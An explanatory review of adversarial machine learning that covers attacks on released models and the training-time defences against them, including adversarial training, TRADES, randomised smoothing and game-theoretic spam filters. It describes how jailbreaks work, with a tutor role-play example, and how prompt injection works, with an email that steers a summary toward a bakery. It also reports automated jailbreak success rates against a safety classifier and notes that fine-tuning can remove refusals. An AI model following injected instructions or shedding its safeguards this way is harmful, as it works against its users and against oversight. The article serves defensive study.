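# Adversarial Learning at Training Time: How It Raises the Cost of Attacking a Model, and What It Cannot Do After Release

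## Attacks on trained models and defences prepared before release

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a spammer could get past an email filter by changing a few well-chosen words without making the message hard to read. Ten years later, another group found that image-recognition networks fail in a similar way when someone changes a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Language models have since made new attacks possible.

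Developers can defend a model before release by training it on attacks, choosing it with attackers' likely responses in mind, or withholding information that would help attackers. A common criticism of all three defences is that the model stops changing after release, while attackers keep learning.

### Training and release

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a program runs examples through the model, measures the error in its output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. When the results are good enough, the developers freeze the weights and release the model, either as an online service or as a file that anyone can download. The same weights then produce every answer until the developers release a new version. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call these periods the training stage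 and the deployment stage in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Attackers can attack a model in either stage. Corrupting the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate subject, and the criticism concerns attacks on a finished model.

Developers have reason to freeze a model's weights because, as Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda*, training updates are unreliable and can ruin a working model. Developers can test a frozen model thoroughly, but they cannot yet verify in advance that a model that keeps learning will stay sound.

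### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a trained model get it wrong. In one demonstration, researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, and a vision model misread the signs, though a person would still have recognised them.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help it was trained or set up to refuse. For example, a pupil might ask a homework tutor set up to give hints but never answers to play a teacher checking a finished worksheet, and the tutor might then write out the whole worksheet with the answers.

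In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the model reads make it act against its user's intent. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to recommend a certain bakery. The summary ends with a recommendation for the bakery. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. They call this attack "indirect prompt injection" and use "prompt injection" more broadly. The victim is usually the user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

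### How researchers describe and count attacks

No defence works against everything, so any claim about one needs a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, may change and wants. Goodfellow illustrates why the threat model matters with an intruder who hopes to fool the face-recognition system at a guarded building's entrance by wearing patterned glasses. If the intruder can only test glasses in front of the guard, each failure risks arrest, so a low error rate is a deterrent. But if the same system is on sale, the intruder can buy a copy, test glasses at home for as long as it takes, and go to the building once with a pair that works.

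An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which means seeing the model's internals, including its weights, to black-box access, which means seeing only its answers. An attacker with white-box access can compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input does the most damage. With black-box access, the attacker has to estimate that direction by trial, or build the attack on a different model and hope that it carries over, which it often does. Neither approach takes much work against an undefended classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

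The experiments repeatedly use two measures. Ordinary accuracy is the share of inputs a model classifies correctly with no attacker present, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when each input is attacked within the threat model. If a model labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and 500 of them after an attacker has altered each as harmfully as the rules allow, its ordinary accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. In practice nobody can try every permitted alteration, so researchers run the best attack they have. The figure they publish is therefore an upper bound, which a better attack could lower. It also applies to only one strength of attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, because the model that is most accurate with no attacker present may lose its accuracy soonest as attacks get stronger.

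The attack success rate is the share of either attack attempts or attack goals that succeed, and the two can differ widely. An attacker who pursues one goal and first succeeds on the hundredth attempt has a success rate of 1% by attempts and 100% by goals. Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), for example, count episodes in *Self-Evolving Defense*. An episode is one run of an AI agent on one task, and a judge model marks the run as harmful or not.

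An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence it faces. Biggio and Roli illustrate why researchers insist on adaptive attacks with a detector for malicious PDF files that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built and attacked themselves in 2013. Their most aggressive attack, which suited simpler, linear detectors, got 0.025% of the malicious files through, and they guessed that the detector's nonlinearity made it robust. Biggio and others then developed a gradient attack on nonlinear detectors, which Šrndić and Laskov later used to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable. Many defences since then have also looked strong until someone attacked them seriously.

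### Three kinds of defence

Robust training prepares a model for the worst input that the threat model allows. Its main form is adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks generated against it. A program takes a training example, searches for the permitted alteration that most misleads the current model, attaches the correct label to the altered example, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that label. It then repeats the search against the updated model. The idea goes back to a spam filter of 2004, and developers now apply it to language models, using jailbreaks instead of altered pictures. According to Vassilev and colleagues, stronger attacks during training give a more resilient model. They also say that the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, and that generating new attacks throughout training takes a lot of computation.

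Game-theoretic design treats the defender and the attacker as players with their own moves and payoffs. For a spam filter, the defender chooses a classifier and the spammer chooses words to insert or delete. The designer looks either for an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its choice alone, or for the best classifier to commit to, given that the spammer will see it and respond. This approach offers mathematical guarantees that plain retraining on attacks lacks, but they depend on questionable assumptions about the attacker. Biggio and Roli write that "adversarial learning is not a (board) game with well-defined rules", and they doubt that real attackers have the goals assumed in the equations. They add that the calculations may take too much computation for large models and datasets.

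Obfuscation means hiding gradients, parameters or other information an attacker would use, without removing the underlying weakness. A developer might keep the weights and training data secret, add randomness to the model's answers, or build the model so that its gradient is no use to an attacker. Attackers usually get around this by training a surrogate model on similar data, perhaps with labels obtained by querying the real model. They attack the surrogate with white-box access, then send the resulting inputs to the target. Biggio and Roli judge that hidden gradients are easy to circumvent this way, but they considered it an open question whether randomised answers do better.

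### What an attacker can do after release

An attacker can try at least five kinds of attack on a released model, and a defence that helps against one may be useless against another.

- Send inputs the defender planned for. If the developer trained an image classifier on small pixel changes, the attacker sends small pixel changes and looks for those the training failed to cover.
- Send inputs nobody planned for. *Fighting Gradients with Gradients* (2021) notes that a different or stronger attacker than the one in the training loop can overcome an adversarially trained model. Biggio and Roli borrow Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "unknown unknowns" for inputs far from anything in the training data, and regard them as the field's main open problem, since a designer can only simulate attacks that somebody has thought of.
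- Reuse a known attack. Goodfellow gives the example of a detector of faked images with 99% accuracy. A propagandist uploads candidates from anonymous accounts until one passes, then spreads that one everywhere, now with the detector's approval. For language models the equivalent is a universal jailbreak, one jailbreak that works across a whole class of forbidden requests.
- Copy the model through its answers, which researchers call model extraction. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) lists querying as only one of several routes; another is to measure side effects of the computation, such as the electromagnetic signals that a chip gives off. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that an exact copy is impossible to extract, but an attacker seldom needs one. A rough copy is enough to practise on, and the closer it comes to the original, the closer the attacker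 comes to white-box access.
- Alter the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can go on training it, and some companies let customers do so through a paid service. A short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, can remove a model's habit of refusing. The attacker then needs no clever input at all.

### Two versions of the criticism

Goodfellow, who helped introduce adversarial training, comes closest to the strong version of the criticism, that training-time defences do nothing about attacks after release. A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who has found one mistake can repeat it for ever. This point also has a formal version in game theory. Goodfellow writes that methods such as adversarial training "do not help at all" against an attacker who does this with ordinary, unaltered inputs. But in the same article he calls adversarial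 training useful against altered inputs, and he wants models that also keep changing after release.

The strong version has a problem as a claim about all attacks. "Training-time" refers only to when the developer does the work, and the attacks that robust training prepares for are inputs sent after release. The strong version therefore needs testing. Researchers can check its prediction that altered inputs will fool a frozen model with adversarial training as often, and with as little effort, as a frozen model without it. The answer could well be different for the other items on the list. For instance, nothing in the procedure of adversarial training obviously stops someone from altering the weights.

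The weak version of the claim is that training-time defences determine how many queries, how much computation, and how much time or money a successful attack takes at first, but cannot respond to attackers. Le and colleagues point out that an attacker can revise the prompt after each failure and learn a little more about where the defence fails, while the defence stays the same, and retraining it for each new family of attacks is expensive. *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (2021) raises the further problem of replacing the old model everywhere it is running. A recent survey, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), also describes existing defences as reactive, built for classes of attack that are already known.

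Le and colleagues measured this imbalance in attacks on the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash. One defence was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier: a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. It cut the success rate of prewritten attack prompts from 25.6% to 8.2%. It made almost no difference against AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker that refines its prompts as it goes, which succeeded 98% of the time without the classifier and 97.9% with it. This is good evidence that a fixed filter can fail against an adaptive attack, but the experiment didn't test adversarial training. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded only 30.3% of the time against GLM 5.2 and 19.4% against Kimi K3, both with no added defence. The three models differ in many ways, so the gap can't be attributed to any one kind of training, but it suggests that frozen models can differ a great deal in how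 hard they are to break.

By definition, frozen weights cannot respond to an attack, but developers can retrain the model, add a filter or ban an account. The weak version therefore depends on how much easier attacks become once somebody has found the first one that works, and how quickly developers can make them difficult again. Making the first attack difficult may still be worthwhile. Vassilev and colleagues argue for adversarial testing before release because it can make an attack require more effort or skill than many would-be attackers can muster. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes a more ambitious remedy, a defence that adapts by itself, as an open problem. Defenders often learn late, if at all, that an attack has worked, and a defence that keeps changing may introduce new vulnerabilities.

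Each kind of evidence on these questions has limits. A theorem covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who breaks those assumptions. In a controlled experiment, researchers attack models with and without a defence under the same conditions, so they can attribute the difference in results to the defence, at least for the attacks tried. Paid or timed attempts on a released system directly measure the money or time an attack initially takes, but the result is only an upper limit because somebody else may find a less expensive or faster way in. Field records and surveys show what attackers actually do, but include only attacks that someone noticed and was willing to report. A case report on a repaired defence can establish that developers responded and how long they took, but not how often repairs succeed.

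## Theory of training against the worst allowed input

Robust training rests on robust optimisation, which looks for weights that keep a model's average error small after an attacker has altered each example as harmfully as the rules allow. The mathematics goes back to work that the statistician Abraham Wald published from 1939 onwards. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to neural networks with this objective:

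min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input and y for its correct label. L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and δ is one of them. The inner maximum is the highest loss the attacker can cause with an allowed change. E averages that loss over all examples, and the outer minimum is the lowest average the developer can reach by choosing the weights. This is a game in which the developer moves first and the attacker replies.

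Much of the theory uses a simple S, in which the attacker may raise or lower each number in the input by at most ε. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white and ε is 0.03, the attacker may brighten or darken each pixel of a photograph by up to 3% of the range. The worst-case loss is hard to compute, but if it is small enough on a photograph, the model classifies every allowed alteration of that photograph correctly, including those that no known attack would find.

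### A linear classifier

For a linear classifier there is an exact formula. The classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and answers +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Its margin on an example is y(w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of the products. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a large one means that the total is far from changing sign. To do the most damage, the attacker moves every input number by the full ε in whichever direction hurts. Each move takes ε times the size of that number's weight off the margin, so the worst-case margin is

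y(w·x + b) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

A linear model with weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = 0 gives the input x = (1, 0.5, 1), labelled +1, a margin of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0. The absolute values of the weights add up to 3.5, so an attacker who can change each input number by up to ε can lower the margin by up to 3.5ε. The attacker can therefore flip the answer once ε exceeds 2.0/3.5, or about 0.57. At ε = 0.6, lowering the first and third numbers and raising the second gives (0.4, 1.1, 0.4) and a margin of −0.1. At ε = 0.5, the worst-case margin is 0.25, so no allowed change flips the answer.

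*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the same sum to explain why models with many inputs are so fragile. Many changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the total. If the weights have an average size of m and there are n inputs, the attack shifts the total by εmn. With ε = 0.01 and m = 0.1, that is a shift of 1 for 1,000 inputs and 100 for 100,000.

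A developer can train a linear classifier directly on the worst-case margin. Logistic regression, a common way to train one, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), and the robust version replaces the ordinary margin with the worst-case one. The formula that Goodfellow and colleagues print for this has a sign that is correct only for y = +1. The robust loss penalizes large weights, but mainly through examples with small margins, since the loss on the others is already close to zero. A standard penalty on the size of the weights does not shrink as the margins grow. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied one to the first layer of a neural network for handwritten digits, even a strength of 0.0025 kept the network from learning properly, whereas adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

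### Approximate search in deep networks

In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the other pixels, and the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed set. Nobody has a practical formula for the highest peak, so training relies on a search.

The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues treats the network as if it were linear near the input. A program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

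x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

For a linear classifier, the one-step method finds the true worst case. In a deep network, the slope of the loss can change along the way, so a full step may overshoot the maximum. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of ordinary examples and one-step attacks, making new attacks as the weights changed. Mądry and colleagues later found that training on one-step attacks fails when ε is large. The network overfits to the narrow range of inputs the method produces and has no resistance to attacks found by a more careful search.

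Their own search, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps:

1. Start from a random point within the allowed set around the training example.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a pixel has left its allowed range, put it back at the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
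5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights on the result, with the original label.

For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. The projection keeps a pixel that starts at 0.5 between 0.2 and 0.8. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they used ε = 8 and 7 steps of size 2, on a scale from 0 to 255.

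Danskin's theorem lets a program improve the weights against the worst input by finding that input, holding it fixed, and computing the gradient for the weights as usual. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact solution to the attacker's problem. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither assumption holds, because common network components are not smooth everywhere and the search for the worst input is approximate. They rely instead on experiments in which the worst-case loss fell steadily during training.

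"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested whether projected gradient descent misses much worse inputs. For each of several images, the search ran from 100,000 random starting points and reached many different peaks in the loss, all of nearly the same height. The paper conjectures that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence but not proof, because an isolated higher peak could exist and an attacker may use something other than gradients. A low loss after projected gradient descent therefore does not certify that a model is safe.

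The network must also be large enough to learn a more curved boundary. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to bend more. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against strong attacks, the networks ended up giving every input the same label.

### Balancing accuracy and robustness with TRADES

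Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error rate into two parts. One is the ordinary error rate. The other, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the model gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an allowed change to push them across. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

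min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term compares the model's answer on the original input with the correct label. The second compares its answers on the original and on the altered input x′, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The objective of Mądry and colleagues has a single term, which compares the answer on the altered input with the label. In TRADES, the developer chooses the weight of the second term, 1/λ. On CIFAR-10, raising this weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from about 27% to 51% and cut ordinary accuracy from 91% to 82%.

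An artificial example shows why the balance matters. The line from 0 to 1 is divided into segments of width ε, labelled −1 and +1 in turn. An attacker can fool a classifier that labels every segment correctly every time, because every point is within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker. TRADES tends towards the first classifier as λ grows and the second as λ shrinks.

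The theorem behind TRADES gives an upper limit on the robust error for two-class problems with any data distribution, and Zhang and colleagues prove that no better limit holds for all distributions. The version for many classes and the search for x′ are heuristics, so a trained TRADES model has no certificate either. The second term needs no labels, so developers can also apply it to unlabelled data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) does this with the help of an ordinary model's predictions. Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, though faster variants exist.

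### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids the search for the worst allowed input and provides a proof of robustness. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) take any classifier and train it on images with random noise added. When the classifier is used, the system makes many noisy copies of each input, classifies them all, and returns the most common answer. The weights stay fixed, but part of the defence runs each time somebody uses the model.

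The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the classifier gives the top class with probability p, and all other classes together with probability 1 − p. Then no change shorter than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a normal distribution has a share p of its probability. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.64.

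The proof bounds how fast the top class can lose its lead as the input changes. Altering the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give the top class 90% of the original cloud, the top class loses most when the boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. Even then, it keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − distance/σ), where p is its original share, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p = 90% and σ = 0.5, the share is about 75% after a move of 0.3 and falls to 50% at 0.64.

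This theorem holds for any network, whatever the attacker knows. The attacker may have the weights, the noise level and unlimited time, and may use a method invented years after release. The strong version of the criticism, that training-time defences do nothing about attacks after release, is therefore false for this threat model. Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius anyone can guarantee if they know only p about the classifier.

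The radius measures straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change one value by about 163 on a colour scale from 0 to 255, 100 values by about 16 each, or all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image by less than 0.5 each. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes how other kinds of noise give guarantees for other measures of distance.

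Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image from the ImageNet collection and left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Making a prediction without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. An attacker may still make the system abstain by bringing the two leading classes close together. More noise extends the possible radius but obscures the image. At a radius of 0.5, their best ImageNet classifier had a certified accuracy of 49% and an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, the best one had a certified accuracy of 12% and an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

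### When robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that in some problems no training method can avoid a loss of accuracy. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 when the label is +1 and −0.03 when it is −1. One weak feature is almost useless by itself, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

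An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so that it points to the wrong label more than 99% of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the shift is too small to flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attacker, but a more accurate classifier must also use the weak features. According to the theorem, a classifier with an ordinary error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when ordinary accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when ordinary accuracy is 96%. This limit holds for every classifier, even with unlimited data, provided the attacker can shift each feature by at least twice the mean of the weak features.

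The same example also supports adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, under slightly stricter conditions, training a linear classifier the ordinary way gives it more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Training the same kind of classifier on the worst case gives it 95% on both measures. Both classifiers are frozen after training, and they differ only in what the developer trained them on.

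The theorem shows that a conflict can exist, but researchers disagree about how often it does. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attacker in the theorem's example does not always produce a proper adversarial example. If the strong feature already points to the wrong class and the attacker reverses the weak features too, the input looks more like an ordinary member of that class, so the "wrong" answer is the sensible one. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the conflict is not intrinsic to image classification, because images from different classes in standard test collections are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. If so, the loss of accuracy in practice comes from the training methods, though knowing that such a classifier exists does not provide a way to find it.

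Two results from October 2026 make the conditions more exact. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems in which the classifier can take any shape. It proves that the best robust boundary lies within a constant times √ε of the most accurate boundary, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth enough. The data must have continuous densities, and one class must become steadily more likely than the other with distance from the boundary. This does not contradict the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, whose example breaks the first condition because its strong feature takes only two values. (Morris and colleagues describe the earlier theorem as one about linear classifiers, but it covers all classifiers.) Their version for finite data may need as many as 1/ε³ᵈ examples,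 where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and ε = 0.1 that is 10³⁰ examples, so the result shows what is possible in principle but offers little help with photographs, which have far more inputs.

The other result concerns linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that even with unlimited data, adversarial training lowers these models' ordinary accuracy by a fixed amount on some problems but not on others.

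### How much data robust training needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many more training examples a model needs to be robust. In their model, each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions, and the two clouds have opposite centres. They set the spread of the clouds so that one training example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy, a number proportional to ε²√d is enough, and √d is 100 for a model with 10,000 inputs. They also prove that if the number of examples is smaller than this by more than a factor of about log d, any learning algorithm will have a robust error rate close to 50%, no better than always giving the same answer.

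The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on how the data are distributed. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs made only of +1s and −1s, which resemble the nearly black-and-white digits of MNIST. A linear classifier again needs many more examples to be robust. But if the classifier first rounds each number to +1 or −1, which removes small alterations, one example is again enough.

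In 2026 researchers settled the more general question of how many examples are enough whatever the distribution of the data. For ordinary learning, the answer depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) proves that the answer for robust learning is the same up to a constant factor, whatever set of changes the attacker may make. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) appeared slightly earlier and proves the same result for cases where some classifier in the family makes no robust errors.

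This is compatible with what Schmidt and colleagues found. Linear classifiers with 10,000 inputs have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so a guarantee that holds for every distribution requires tens of thousands of examples or more, with or without an attacker. The cloud model is far easier to learn from than the worst distribution, and the number of examples that robust learning needs there is large only compared with the single example that ordinary learning needs.

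The 2026 theorem also has conditions that a developer of neural networks cannot easily meet. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method trains robust classifiers on many random subsets of the data and combines them by vote. Each classifier must be an exact solution to the min-max problem on its subset, which nobody can find for a deep network. The combined classifier usually isn't a member of the original family. Montasser, Hanneke and Nathan Srebro showed in 2019 that this can be unavoidable, since for some simple families no method that returns a single member can learn robustly. The exact version of the method needs a classifier for every possible subset, and even the shortened version may need exponentially many.

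*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers the weaker goal of protecting against most allowed changes instead of all of them. It proves that in some cases this reduces the data needed to the amount ordinary learning needs. This goal is attractive for handling random faults, but an attacker would search for the changes that aren't covered.

### Attacks outside the formula

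None of these guarantees extends beyond S. In the linear example, the classifier is safe at ε = 0.57 but fails at 0.58. Mądry and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where the accuracy of a network trained with ε = 0.3 dropped sharply just beyond that value. The developer can't solve this by making ε very large, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell them apart.

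Rotating a photograph by a few degrees is harder to cover, because it changes many pixels by far more than a typical ε even though a person barely notices. Tsipras and colleagues say that the right choice of S, the set of allowed changes, depends on the application. Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem holds for any S, which could in principle include every rewording of a harmful request, but the learner has to know S in advance, and nobody can write out that set for jailbreaks.

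The objective also holds the weights fixed while the attacker changes the input. An attacker who fine-tunes a downloaded model changes the weights θ, so the theorems about inputs do not apply to the resulting model. A smoothing certificate, for example, depends on a probability measured with the old weights.

The outer part of the formula averages over examples, but an attacker can often choose which example to attack. If a model has a robust accuracy of 90%, an attacker who must make it misclassify one particular photograph will usually fail, but one who can use any photograph needs to try only about ten on average, given a good enough search.

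## Game theory of attacker and defender

Training against the worst allowed input is already a very simple game, in which the attacker wants only to raise the model's loss and can make any change inside the allowed set without penalty. Real attackers have limited resources, and their changes can undermine their own goals. A spammer who rewrites an advert until a filter accepts it may end up with an email that no longer sells anything. Game theory can take these constraints into account. It also specifies who moves first, which is central to the criticism of frozen models.

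### A filter built around the spammer's reply

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game in which each change to an email reduces the spammer's gain. Their filter used naive Bayes, a common method that gives each word a score for how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the scores and blocks the email if the total is above a threshold.

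The spammer's best reply is the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, provided those changes cost less than a delivered email is worth. Suppose an email is 5 points over the threshold and each added word costs 1. The most useful innocent words lower the total by 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.8 points. The first three lower it by only 4.5 points, so the spammer adds all four, at a total cost of 4. This is worthwhile if a delivered email is worth 20, but an email that needs more than 20 added words isn't worth disguising.

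The defender can work out the same reply in advance and correct the filter's probabilities for it:

P′(x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every email x that the spammer would send as x′

Spammers would disguise their emails, and many of these would end up just below the threshold. So an email there becomes suspicious, while one that openly looks like spam becomes less suspicious.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on a collection with 481 spam emails. The ordinary filter missed 94 of them when they were undisguised. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, the ordinary filter missed all 481 and the corrected filter missed 93. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the corrected filter missed 164. The corrected filter also blocked slightly fewer legitimate emails.

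These results depend on the order of moves. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knows the ordinary filter perfectly and believes it is still running, so the defender moves last. After a real release, the spammer can study the corrected filter and adapt to it.

### Counting the queries an evasion takes

Spammers rarely have perfect knowledge of a filter, but they can send test emails to an account behind it and see which ones arrive. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) proposed measuring a filter's security by how many such queries an attacker needs. The attacker starts with one blocked email and one accepted email, and has a cost function that scores every possible email, for example by the number of words that differ from the ideal advert. The goal is to find an accepted email whose score is at most k times the lowest score of any accepted email. A type of classifier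 counts as easy to evade if the number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features and the size of the classifier's description.

By this measure, linear classifiers are easy to evade. If the features are continuous and the cost of a change is proportional to its size, the lowest-cost evasion changes only the feature that moves the score most per unit of cost. The attacker can estimate each feature's weight by changing that feature until the classifier's answer flips, and can get as close to the lowest-cost evasion as desired.

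Features such as the presence or absence of a word are harder for the attacker because they can't be adjusted gradually. Even determining whether a given word can affect the answer is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know every word's effect. Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from the accepted email and keeps making it more like the advert, as long as the filter still accepts it. They prove that the final email differs from the advert by at most twice the minimum number of words needed to pass the filter.

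They tested the procedure on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. One was naive Bayes and the other was maximum-entropy, which is also linear but sets its weights differently. The table gives medians for the runs in which the attacker found a starting point, which excludes 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum-entropy runs.

| Filter | Words the attacker could use | Queries | Words changed |
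| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 261,000 | 23 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 119,000 | 10 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common ones | 25,000 | 34 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common ones | 10,000 | 12 |

Both filters were trained on the same emails and then frozen, yet one took more than twice as many queries to evade as the other. Lowd and Meek attribute the difference to the maximum-entropy filter's larger number of heavily weighted words, which gave the attacker a wider choice of effective changes. Neither filter was trained to resist attacks, but the experiment shows that the way a developer trains a fixed model can affect how many queries the first evasion takes.

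The query counts are upper limits, since the procedure was designed to be easy to analyse and an attacker who knows about spam could use far fewer. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) later extended the theory to classifiers that divide the inputs into two sets, one of them convex (without dents or holes). It proves that an attacker can evade such a classifier with close to the smallest possible change to the input, using polynomially many queries and without reconstructing the boundary between the sets.

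### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, one for each player, in which neither player would do better by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game has one if every change either costs 1 or is impossible, but they left the general case open. Computing an equilibrium is usually infeasible because there are too many possible filters. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different emails, and therefore 2¹⁰²⁴ different filters.

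*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) argues that an attacker has good reason to play a Nash equilibrium only if the game has a single equilibrium and both players move at the same time, know each other's costs and options, and act rationally. If there are two equilibria and each player follows a different one, both may do arbitrarily badly.

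A released model breaks the first condition if attackers can probe it before they act. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, replies after seeing that choice. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the defender the leader. The defender chooses the weights w that solve

min over w of D(w, r(w)), where r(w) is the reply r that minimises A(w, r)

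D is the defender's cost and A is the attacker's. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the defender's best commitment and the attacker's reply to it. If several replies are equally good for the attacker, the defender plans for the most harmful one.

Such problems are hard in general, but Brückner and Scheffer found a version with a simple solution. Suppose a sender minimizes an email's spam score plus ρ/2 times the squared distance the sender moves the email's features. The sender's best reply is to subtract w/ρ from the features, where w is the vector of the filter's weights. This lowers the score by the sum of the squared weights divided by ρ. If the squared weights add up to 4 and ρ is 8, every email's score falls by 0.5.

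The defender can account for this fall in scores during training. A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, is trained to give spam a score of at least 1 and legitimate mail a score of at most −1. The Stackelberg version is trained to give spam at least 1.5 and legitimate mail at most −0.5 before the senders react. Legitimate scores move too because the model treats all senders as one player.

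The attacker's and defender's goals need not be exact opposites. The min-max objective of robust training defines a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is the other's gain. But a fraudster who sends spam wants profit, while the email provider wants to catch spam without blocking legitimate mail. A defender who assumes that the attacker only wants to maximize the defender's loss may give up accuracy to stop attacks that nobody would find worthwhile.

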